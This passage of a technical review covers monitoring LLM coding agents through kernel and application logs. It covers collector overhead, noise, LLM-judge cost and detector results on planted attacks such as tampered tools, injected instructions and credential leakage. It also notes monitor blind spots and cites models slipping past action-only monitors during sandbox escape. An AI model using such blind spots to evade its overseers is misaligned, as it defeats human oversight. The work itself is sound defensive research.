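Start-up took so long mainly because the container software had to prepare images of several gigabytes. Excluding start-up, tools took 20 per cent of the time with Haiku and 35 per cent with GLM.

If tools take a share *p* of the time and collection lengthens their work by a fraction *s*, the whole task lengthens by a fraction *ps*. A 10 per cent slowdown in the tools would therefore add only 2 to 3.5 per cent to the task. But waiting cannot explain the whole difference from the benchmarks, because if collection made every tool take five times as long (*s* = 4), the task would still take 80 to 140 per cent longer. Some tasks also involve little waiting, with tools taking up to 86 per cent of the time.

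The tools themselves must therefore slow down much less than the benchmarks did. One reason is that the benchmarks make system calls almost continuously, while compilers and tests also spend time on calculation. Another is that AgentSight filters out other programs' events in the kernel, which added less overhead than filtering in user space in tests by Houssel and colleagues.

These systems also record fewer kinds of system call than the 80 in the general comparison of collectors. Agent-Warden, for example, records only process lifecycle events and reads, writes and renames of regular files. ActPlane checks its rules inside the kernel and reports only matches. Since no rule matched in its overhead tests, its figures do not include the overhead of writing and storing a log.

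With 32 rules, ActPlane raised the median time to start a program from 248 to 315 microseconds, and the median time to open a file from 0.6 to 6.9 microseconds. In ACE, King and colleagues' collection of agent activity, the median counts for harmless sessions are 7 program starts, 30 new processes or threads, 633 file opens and 29 connections. ActPlane would add about 5 milliseconds to a session with these counts, or 0.06 per cent of the median session length of 8.8 seconds. The 1.9 per cent measured in the replay is much higher, so it probably includes other overhead or random variation over the three trials. A search that opened 100,000 files would take about 0.6 seconds longer.

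### Many agents on one machine

Elapsed time does not include work that a collector does on an otherwise idle processor core, and a 24-core machine running one agent nearly always has an idle core. A hosting company will want to run as many agents as the machine can hold, and the collector may then take processor time from them.

In the AgentCgroup measurements, an agent with Haiku used an average of 13.2 per cent of one core, and one with GLM used 7.6 per cent. An agent's peak memory could reach 2 to 4 gigabytes, so a machine with 128 gigabytes could guarantee enough for 32 to 64 agents. Sixty-four agents with Haiku would use about 8.4 cores, or 35 per cent of the processor. If collecting audit logs used another 5 per cent of a core for each agent, the user of a single agent would not notice, but 64 agents would need 3.2 more cores.

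The machine would still have spare capacity on average, but agents use resources in bursts of one or two seconds when their tools run. One agent can use more than 1.75 cores during a burst. If half of the 64 agents ran their tests at once, they could need 56 cores on a machine with 24, and any processor time the collector used would delay them.

ActPlane's kernel compilation is a better guide to overhead on a fully loaded machine than its replay of tool actions. The compilation ran 24 jobs at once on 24 cores, which left little idle time to hide the overhead, and it took 6.5 per cent longer. Of the four evaluations, only Agent-Warden's reports processor time, which rose by 0.6 to 3.7 per cent across the whole system.

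Memory may matter more, because it limits the number of agents before other resources do. AgentLoupe uses a 64-megabyte buffer for the text of conversations with the model. One buffer for the whole machine would use little memory, but a separate one for each of 64 containers would take 4 gigabytes. The agents would need about 12 gigabytes even when their tools were idle. None of the four overhead tests measured the collector's memory use.

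One test of AgentCgroup, a resource controller, replayed three agent sessions that together needed about 1,233 megabytes of memory but had only 1,100. Under ordinary memory limits, the kernel killed one session. A real agent would have lost its conversation and might have taken a different approach after restarting. AgentCgroup instead slowed the two less important sessions, and all three finished.

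When several agents produce bursts of events at once, they can overflow a shared buffer. The overhead tests did not count lost records, so their low overhead figures do not show that the logs were complete.

### Where the noise comes from

When an agent repairs a failing test, its ordinary steps can fill the log with events that an investigator does not need.

A search may open every file in the repository to look for one word. Installing a package downloads and unpacks archives, writes their files and sometimes runs scripts or a compiler. A build can start a separate compiler process for each source file, and each process opens many of the same files. Running tests starts an interpreter, loads its libraries and often creates temporary files.

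In the AgentCgroup study, running tests took 73 per cent of shell command time with Haiku and 45 per cent with GLM. Package installation took about 10 per cent. Time is only a rough guide to noise, since a test can compute for a minute with few system calls, while a search can open thousands of files in a second.

Agents also add noise by repeating commands. The same test command ran at least three times in a row in 85 per cent of tasks with Haiku and 97 per cent with GLM. One agent repeated a command 56 times. A collector would record each repetition in full, although an investigator might need only the first run and the changes between runs.

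The agent's own software also produces events that have little to do with the user's request. Claude Code starts a shell for each command and keeps hidden temporary files for its cache and for communication between its processes. When programs load their libraries, they may open system files such as /etc/passwd, which lists the machine's accounts. King and colleagues applied Falco's default rules to ACE. The rule for hidden files fired in 99.9 per cent of harmless sessions, and the rule for shells started by server programs fired in 99.3 per cent.

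This background differs between agents. Every ACE session used at least one path under /tmp because Claude Code writes there. King and colleagues also recorded sessions with a simpler agent program that keeps results in memory, and 57 per cent of those sessions used no path under /tmp. An administrator who tunes a filter for one agent may therefore have to retune it for another.

AgentLoupe can drop events for paths known to be noisy, but this can also remove evidence. In one attack that King and colleagues describe, a tampered tool copies passwords into a hidden file in /tmp, and a filter that excluded /tmp would drop the record of that write. Package installation is also a common source of noise, but malicious code can reach the machine that way, so an administrator cannot safely exclude all of it.

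### What an event count includes

The number of events in a session depends on what the collector records and on how much filtering has already taken place:

| Session | Count | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, hidden instructions on a web page | 521 | After filtering to the agent's process tree |
| The same session | 37 | After merging |
| AgentSight, team of six agents | 3,153 | After merging |
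| AgentLoupe, scheduled job | 165 | Raw log entries, including parts of the conversation |
| AgentLoupe, instruction planted in AGENTS.md | 126 | Raw log entries from two sessions |
| ACE, average session | About 3,500 | Fifteen kinds of kernel event from one container, before merging |

Merging reduced the first AgentSight session to a fourteenth of its original size. At the same ratio, the team of six would have produced about 44,000 events before merging, but the ratio may be higher for teams that keep retrying the same operations.

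AgentLoupe's counts are low partly because its log consists of pieces of conversation and records of label transfers, so they cannot be compared directly with ACE's counts of kernel events. The ACE average is probably higher than a typical session's count because a few sessions were extremely busy. The median harmless session had 90 times as many file opens as program starts. A log of program starts alone would be short, but it would not show which files those programs used.

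### The cost of having a model read everything

An LLM could read the whole log and decide which events matter. At an assumed 60 tokens per event, an average ACE session would take

3,500 × 60 = 210,000 tokens.

Sixty tokens is enough for a compact line with a time, process, operation and path. Raw Linux audit events would need far more.

King and colleagues list 2026 prices of $0.15 per million input tokens for Qwen3-80B and $1.00 for Claude Haiku 4.5. At those prices, reading the session's log once would cost about 3 cents with Qwen and 21 cents with Haiku. The agent in ACE also used Haiku, and its model calls cost only about 4 cents per session, so having Haiku read the log would cost about five times as much as running the agent. The agent itself read about 230,000 tokens of repeated text per session, but the provider had stored that text from earlier calls and charged a tenth of the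 normal price for it. A new log would not get this discount the first time it was read.

To stop harm before it happens, a monitor has to read the log during the session. Suppose it makes *k* evenly spaced checks and rereads everything so far each time. The total is

210,000 × (*k* + 1) ÷ 2 tokens,

or about 1.2 million for ten checks. The discount for repeated text would reduce the price of the later checks, though not the number of tokens.

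Longer tasks would produce more events and tokens. ACE sessions lasted 15 seconds on average. If the number of events grew in proportion to time, a 5.8-minute coding task would produce about 82,000 events and 4.9 million tokens. This is a rough estimate, because a long task may include more waiting.

Giving an LLM judge a short summary of a session's kernel events is much cheaper than giving it the full log, but the judge cannot detect events that the summary leaves out. King and colleagues used such summaries, and their 211,386 judgments cost about $288 in total, or 0.14 cents each. The input averaged about 7,600 tokens, including instructions and sometimes examples, though some of the judgments used only the application-layer record.

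### Using rules to choose what a model reads

Another way to save tokens is to use rules that need little compute to choose which actions a model examines. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested this on agent traces, which contain tool calls, reasoning and messages, rather than on kernel events.

Some rules examine a single action, such as a shell command with a certain pattern in its arguments. Others look for a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. If a rule matches, the monitor pauses the action. An LLM then reads the task description and the agent's recent records and labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious label or three suspicious ones are enough to flag the run.

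A second LLM improves the rules and the auditor's instructions by studying mistakes on training data. It keeps a revision only if it raises the score

true-positive rate − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (tokens used ÷ tokens used at the start).

The researchers then tested the monitor on 149 recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a set of workplace tasks:

| What the LLM audits | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
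|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 66 of 81 (81.5%) | 8 of 68 (11.8%) | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions chosen by the original rules | 30 of 81 (37.0%) | 9 of 68 (13.2%) | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions chosen by the improved rules | 59 of 81 (72.8%) | 4 of 68 (5.9%) | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Compared with auditing every action, the improved version used 69 per cent fewer tokens and flagged seven fewer harmful runs and four fewer harmless ones. The original rules show that a poor selection of actions can save little and miss most of the harm, though better instructions for the auditor also contributed to the improvement.

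Ten harmful runs raised an alarm only when the LLM audited every action. In five of them, the rules had skipped the important action. Two of the skipped actions were browser clicks that the trace identified only by number, so the rules had no record of what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the LLM received the relevant actions but rated their severity too low.

The detection figures also depend on refusals by the auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which sometimes would not examine a trace because of its harmful content. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as an alarm. Without these alarms, detection could fall as low as 55.6 per cent for the improved rules and 64.2 per cent for auditing everything. In one case, the word "silently" in the task description was enough to cause a refusal.

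More than half of the test runs were harmful, which would be unusual in normal use. If only 10 of 1,000 runs were harmful, the improved version would flag about 7 of them and 58 harmless runs. Auditing every action would flag about 8 harmful runs and 117 harmless ones. Fewer false alarms could then matter as much to an operator as lower token use. But the false-positive rate may not be stable, since improving the rules doubled it from 12.1 to 24.2 per cent on a separate validation set.

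Rules for kernel events would have to be more selective than rules for tool calls, because a session contains far more kernel events. At 60 tokens per event, a budget of 14,600 tokens would leave room for about 240 of the 3,500 events in an average ACE session, even if the auditor's instructions used no tokens. The median harmless session has 633 file opens alone. Selecting only opens of files with sensitive names would help, but Claude Code can open /etc/passwd when it starts, so a simple rule for that file would also select events from harmless sessions.

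## How well kernel events reveal harmful behaviour by LLM agents

A detector that weighs many kernel events together might separate harmful sessions from harmless ones, which a rule that matches every session cannot do. King and colleagues tested this with ACE, a collection of 4,047 agent sessions with both kernel events and application-layer evidence. Detectors using only kernel events separated harmful from harmless sessions well above chance, and most detectors did better with both kinds of evidence. It is less clear how many false alarms such a detector would raise while looking for unfamiliar attacks.

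### The sessions in ACE

Each session is one run of Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 in its own container, where strace records 15 kinds of system call. The application-layer evidence consists of the user's prompt, a transcript of the agent's messages and tool calls, and descriptions of the available tools. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside programs.

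The sessions cover 17 threat models, most of which combine a way of reaching the agent with a harmful action. The attack may come from a tampered MCP tool, text planted in something the agent reads, or a user who disguises a harmful request as a normal task. The 12 types of attack include stealing credentials, running an injected command and exhausting the machine's resources. King and colleagues grouped them into seven families.

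Setting up an attack did not guarantee that it would work, so they labelled each session by what happened:

| What happened | Sessions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| There was no attack | 1,225 | Harmless |
| The agent never used the tool that carried the attack | 1,002 | Harmless |
| The agent used it, but this kind of attack leaves no trace in either record | 66 | Harmless |
| The agent used it, but the expected trace did not appear | 396 | Left out |
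| The expected trace appeared | 1,358 | Harmful |

### Features and detectors

Four of the ten detectors take numbers as input, so King and colleagues reduced each session's kernel events to 57 features. Forty-two of these cover 14 system calls, with three features for each call: its count, the logarithm of that count and its share of all calls. The others are totals, comparisons between pairs of calls (such as writes to reads), and the numbers of different addresses and paths. The 29 application features include the length of the prompt, the number of failed tool calls and how often the tool descriptions contain orders. No feature contains a file name or an address.

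Two of these four detectors, AdaBoost and XGBoost, combine many small decision trees. The other two, TabPFN and TabICL, are neural networks pretrained on other tables of data.

The remaining six detectors are language models. Their application evidence was the transcript and the tool descriptions. Their kernel evidence was a short summary listing the number of calls of each kind, every address contacted and every path used under /tmp. Three large Qwen models judged sessions using written descriptions of attacks and 14 labelled examples. King and colleagues fine-tuned the other three, which are smaller, by training them further on ACE sessions.

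### Detecting unfamiliar attacks

To imitate a new kind of attack, King and colleagues removed one family from the training data and the examples, then tested the detectors on that family. They repeated this for all seven families and averaged the AUROCs:

| Detector | Application evidence | Kernel evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.689 | 0.733 | 0.840 |
| XGBoost | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
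| TabPFN | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| TabICL | 0.636 | 0.764 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.672 | 0.741 | 0.723 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.713 | 0.901 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |
| Falco's default rules | – | 0.572 | – |

Adding kernel evidence to application evidence improved all ten trained or instructed detectors, and the 95 per cent interval for each gain excluded zero. Adding application evidence to kernel evidence clearly helped four detectors, including XGBoost, and clearly harmed Llama. For the other five, the interval included zero. King and colleagues suggest that Llama learned details of the application evidence that did not carry over to new attacks.

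When every attack family appeared in the training data, XGBoost scored 0.931 with kernel evidence alone and 0.988 with both kinds of evidence. Attacks from families missing from the training data were much harder to detect.

The application evidence lacked the user's first prompt in 1,176 sessions, which could have made it look weaker than it is. However, when King and colleagues scored only the sessions that had a prompt, all six language models still did better with kernel evidence, or with both kinds, than with application evidence alone.

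Llama's AUROC of 0.922 on kernel evidence is the best in the table, but it depended heavily on the addresses and /tmp paths in the summary. When King and colleagues replaced these with placeholders in both training and testing, Llama's score fell to 0.759, about the same as XGBoost's. One possible reason is that the same team wrote the attacks in every family, so file names in an attack from an unfamiliar family may resemble names in the training data. A real attacker would not share the team's naming habits. But placeholders also hide legitimate clues, such as an unusual destination, so the drop probably overstates the effect of shared names.

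The large Qwen models judged sessions poorly without guidance. Qwen3-235B scored 0.520, close to guessing, when it was given both kinds of evidence and simply asked to judge the session. Descriptions of attacks raised the score to 0.747, and the labelled examples raised it to 0.829.

Falco did badly because at least one of its rules fired in every session, harmless or harmful. King and colleagues scored each session by the number of different rules that fired, which gave AUROCs from 0.42 for attacks that try to persist on the machine to 0.78 for resource exhaustion. A few rules were somewhat informative. For example, the rule for connections to unusual ports fired in 13.4 per cent of harmful sessions and 4.6 per cent of harmless ones.

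These results apply to untuned rules, and an administrator would normally add exceptions for the agent's routine behaviour. King and colleagues had to rewrite the rules to work with strace, and the rewritten versions may match more events than the originals. One of the rules that fired almost everywhere is meant to detect shells started by server programs, and Claude Code is not a server program.

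### Why typical sessions look alike

In a harmful session, the agent usually still starts up, loads its libraries and does the user's task, and the attack adds a little activity to this. In one example from the study, stealing credentials takes four calls: open the file, read it, connect to a server and send the contents. A typical harmless session already opens hundreds of files, so one more barely changes the total.

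The table compares all 1,225 attack-free sessions with the 1,358 harmful ones. The 99th percentile is the value that 99 per cent of sessions do not exceed:

| Count per session | Median, harmless | Median, harmful | 90th percentile, harmful | 99th percentile, harmless | 99th percentile, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program starts | 7 | 7 | 26 | 63 | 23,453 |
| New processes or threads | 30 | 30 | 91 | 420 | 23,493 |
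| File opens | 633 | 674 | 2,482 | 7,652 | 235,186 |
| Connections | 29 | 31 | 67 | 259 | 93,907 |
| Calls that send data | 24 | 28 | 74 | 241 | 251 |
| Different external addresses | 11 | 11 | 20 | 40 | 41 |
| Different /tmp paths | 1 | 2 | 10 | 37 | 29,961 |

The medians are nearly equal, but some of the extremes differ by a factor of several hundred. Resource-exhaustion attacks, which make up 109 of the harmful sessions, probably produced many of the largest values because they repeat the same action in a loop.

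An alarm on one of these counts would therefore catch few attacks. In every row, at least 90 per cent of harmful sessions fall below the 99th percentile for harmless sessions, so a threshold set there would flag 1 per cent of harmless sessions and at most 10 per cent of harmful ones.

The trained detectors must use more than these extremes. Suppose that 10 per cent of harmful sessions scored higher than every harmless one and the other 90 per cent were impossible to tell apart from harmless sessions. The AUROC would be

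0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

XGBoost reached 0.750 on kernel evidence, so it must also have used features not in the table, or combinations of counts. For example, a session's number of writes may be normal overall but unusually high for how little it read.

How much activity a harmless session produces also depends on its task. ACE sessions were short, and only 1 per cent of those without attacks started more than 63 programs. Building a large software project can easily start more than that, so a detector trained on ACE could mistake an ordinary build for an attack.

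### Attacks that appear in only one record

Kernel evidence is much better for some attacks than for others. The next table gives AUROCs averaged over the ten detectors, with every family present in the training data, so the scores are higher than they would be for new attacks:

| Attack | Harmful sessions | Application evidence | Kernel evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent leakage through a log | 244 | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
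| Direct reading of credentials | 227 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Manipulation through retrieved text | 53 | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulation of the agent's preferences | 29 | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

In silent leakage, a tool does what the user asked but also reads credentials and writes them to a log file. The kernel records the read and the write, but the transcript contains only an ordinary request and answer because neither operation passes through the conversation.

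Manipulation through retrieved text shows the opposite pattern. The agent looks something up, and the text it finds contains instructions that change its answer. The planted text appears in the transcript, but the agent makes much the same system calls as it would with a harmless document. The kernel score of 0.703 is still above chance, which is surprising given how similar the calls are. The detectors may have picked up some other difference between the sessions, such as their length.

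Checking a tool before the agent uses it would have missed most of the tampering. King and colleagues ran Cisco's mcp-scanner, which searches tool descriptions for suspicious wording, on the sessions that used MCP tools. It flagged 15.9 per cent of the harmful sessions and 16.3 per cent of the others. Of the 82 malicious versions of tools, 52 had the same description as the original, so a scanner that reads only descriptions could not detect them.

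Some harmful changes may also be impossible to recognise from system calls. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) uses data from auditd, eBPF, Sysdig and other sources to examine attacks on the state that an agent keeps on its own machine. Defences in the operating system worked in most cases, but a small group of attacks remained "structurally indistinguishable at the OS level". For instance, an agent may update its own memory file as part of its job, and the system calls can be the same whether the new text is useful or planted by an attacker.

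### Counts compared with sequences

A summary of counts discards the order of events, which sequence detectors treat as the main evidence. King and colleagues tested whether this loses information by training four neural networks on the full stream of system calls and testing them on unfamiliar families:

| Detector | Input | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM trained on harmless sessions | Calls in order | 0.517 |
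| BERT | Windows of calls in order | 0.553 |
| Set Transformer | Calls, order ignored | 0.576 |
| Set Transformer | Calls with details such as path and address, order ignored | 0.578 |
| BERT | The short summary | 0.836 |

The two rows for BERT, a language model from 2018, are the most informative comparison because they use the same kind of network. The summary raised BERT's AUROC by 0.283. However, the summary also lists addresses and /tmp paths in readable form, and Llama's results suggest that these names could account for part of the gain.

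The networks that used the order of calls did no better than those that ignored it. King and colleagues attribute the LSTM's poor result to the sessions, which are short and use many different tools, whereas earlier work on system-call sequences studied long-running programs that do much the same thing each day. These four models could not use the order of events in ACE, but a model with more training data might still find useful patterns in it.

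The large Qwen models gave a similar result without training on ACE. Given attack descriptions but no examples, they had an average AUROC of 0.669 when they read the summary and 0.583 when they read every event in order. Giving a model the whole log can therefore take more compute and produce worse results.

### A different agent

A detector might learn the habits of Claude Code instead of the signs of an attack. To check this, King and colleagues recorded another 592 sessions with the model Devstral 2 and a simple agent program of their own. They trained or instructed four detectors using only ACE sessions, then tested them on the new agent. The attacks belonged to five families that the detectors already knew:

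| Detector | Evidence | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B | Both | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Kernel | 0.849 |
| XGBoost | Both | 0.842 |
| TabPFN | Both | 0.662 |

TabPFN failed largely because of one feature, the number of different paths under /tmp. This count was never zero in the ACE training data, because Claude Code always writes to /tmp, but it was often zero for the new agent, and TabPFN handled those zeros incorrectly. Its AUROC was 0.418 on credential theft and 0.487 on injected commands, both worse than guessing. XGBoost used the same features but relied on this one much less.

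Qwen's near-perfect score comes from sessions that repeated only 13 attack set-ups and seven harmless tasks many times, so a detector could do well by recognising the tasks. The test also changed only the agent. No result covers a new agent and a new family of attacks together, although an operator could easily face both.

### Labels that depend on kernel events

King and colleagues labelled sessions in a way that may favour kernel evidence. Most attack designs came with a written description of the expected trace, such as opening a credential file and then sending data to a certain address. A session counted as harmful only if that trace appeared. Of the 141 designs, 70 defined the trace using kernel events alone, 57 included application evidence, and 14 had no expected trace. The kernel log therefore determined the label for about half of the designs, and the detectors received a summary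 of the same log.

Excluding the 396 sessions without the expected trace may also have made the task easier, because they include attacks that partly worked or worked in an unexpected way.

In the first of three checks on this problem, King and colleagues rescored seven trained detectors with most of the omitted sessions counted as harmful. Changes in AUROC ranged from −0.045 to +0.010 across the three kinds of evidence. This is reassuring, but the added sessions made up only about a fifth of the enlarged harmful group, so AUROC could stay about the same even if the detectors ranked them much lower than the other harmful sessions. When sessions in which the attack never started also counted as harmful, AUROC fell by 0.081 to 0.179. That drop is less worrying, because the agent did nothing harmful in those sessions.

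The second check used only 239 harmful sessions in which the attack's main trace appeared in the application evidence, sometimes alongside a kernel trace. On unfamiliar families, the fine-tuned language models, TabPFN and TabICL still did better with kernel evidence. This is the strongest reply, because labels based only on kernel events cannot explain the result.

XGBoost and AdaBoost scored 0.750 and 0.733 on kernel evidence, even though they received only counts and ratios and so could not detect the particular file or address named in a label. But a count can overlap with a label. If the expected trace is at least three program starts, for example, the number of program starts partly determines the label.

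Together, the checks make it unlikely that the labels created the whole advantage of kernel evidence, but they do not establish how much the labels contributed. Measuring that would require judging harm from a source that the detectors never received, such as the final state of the files or a record kept by the server that received the stolen data.

### From AUROC to alarms

An AUROC does not give the share of attacks caught at a tolerable rate of false alarms. King and colleagues report this only for sessions that used MCP tools, 731 of them harmful and 1,140 not, and only with every attack family present in the training data or examples:

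| Detector | Evidence | Caught at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Both | 86.2% | 93.6% | 97.0% |
| TabPFN | Both | 85.6% | 92.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Kernel | 82.2% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-80B | Both | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.3% |

Qwen's result shows that an AUROC can be misleading. The model outputs its confidence as a number and often repeats the same one, so no threshold can separate the many sessions with identical scores. An operator who allowed 5 per cent false positives would detect almost no harmful behaviour. The figures for all four detectors are also somewhat optimistic, because King and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test sessions.

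Suppose an organisation runs 10,000 sessions a day and 10 are harmful. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, XGBoost would catch about 9 harmful sessions and flag about 100 harmless ones. An analyst could perhaps check the 109 flagged sessions each day, but only one in 12 would be harmful.

Unfamiliar attacks would be harder, though the study gives no figures for them at these thresholds. A rough estimate is possible by assuming that the scores of harmful and harmless sessions follow two bell curves of equal width. If *A* is the AUROC and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of attacks caught at 1 per cent false positives is

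Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(*A*) − 2.33).

This gives a detection rate of 81 per cent for XGBoost's AUROC of 0.988 on familiar attacks, close to the 86 per cent measured on the MCP sessions. It gives about 19 per cent for XGBoost's 0.850 on unfamiliar attacks, so the same organisation would catch 2 of its 10 harmful sessions and get about 100 false alarms. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the estimate could be well off, but it shows that a detector with an AUROC of 0.850 can miss most attacks.

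### What the attacks and the agent represent

King and colleagues planted every attack in ACE. For safety, the attacks stole fake credentials, and a dummy server inside the laboratory answered all connections to the outside. As a result, connections that might fail on a real network succeeded, which changes the pattern of calls that follows. The harmless sessions also consisted of assigned tasks, so they may lack the unusual but innocent behaviour that causes false alarms at a real site.

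One small model from 2025 generated all the sessions in the main collection. In three of the 17 threat models, it refused the harmful step every time, so those three supplied no harmful sessions. A newer model might refuse other attacks or carry them out with different commands. The test with Devstral 2 suggests that some detectors still work when the model changes, but it covers only one other model.

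The detectors judged each session from its full record after it had ended. They could help an investigator find sessions to examine, but ACE does not show whether they could recognise an attack early enough to stop it. It also excludes attacks that develop over several sessions or pass between agents.

In every ACE attack, the harm came from an outsider or a malicious user, and none of the agents had instructions to avoid a monitor. A model that was itself trying to avoid detection could be harder to detect. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when models were told to escape a simulated sandbox, recent ones got past a monitor that was given only their actions more often than earlier ones did.
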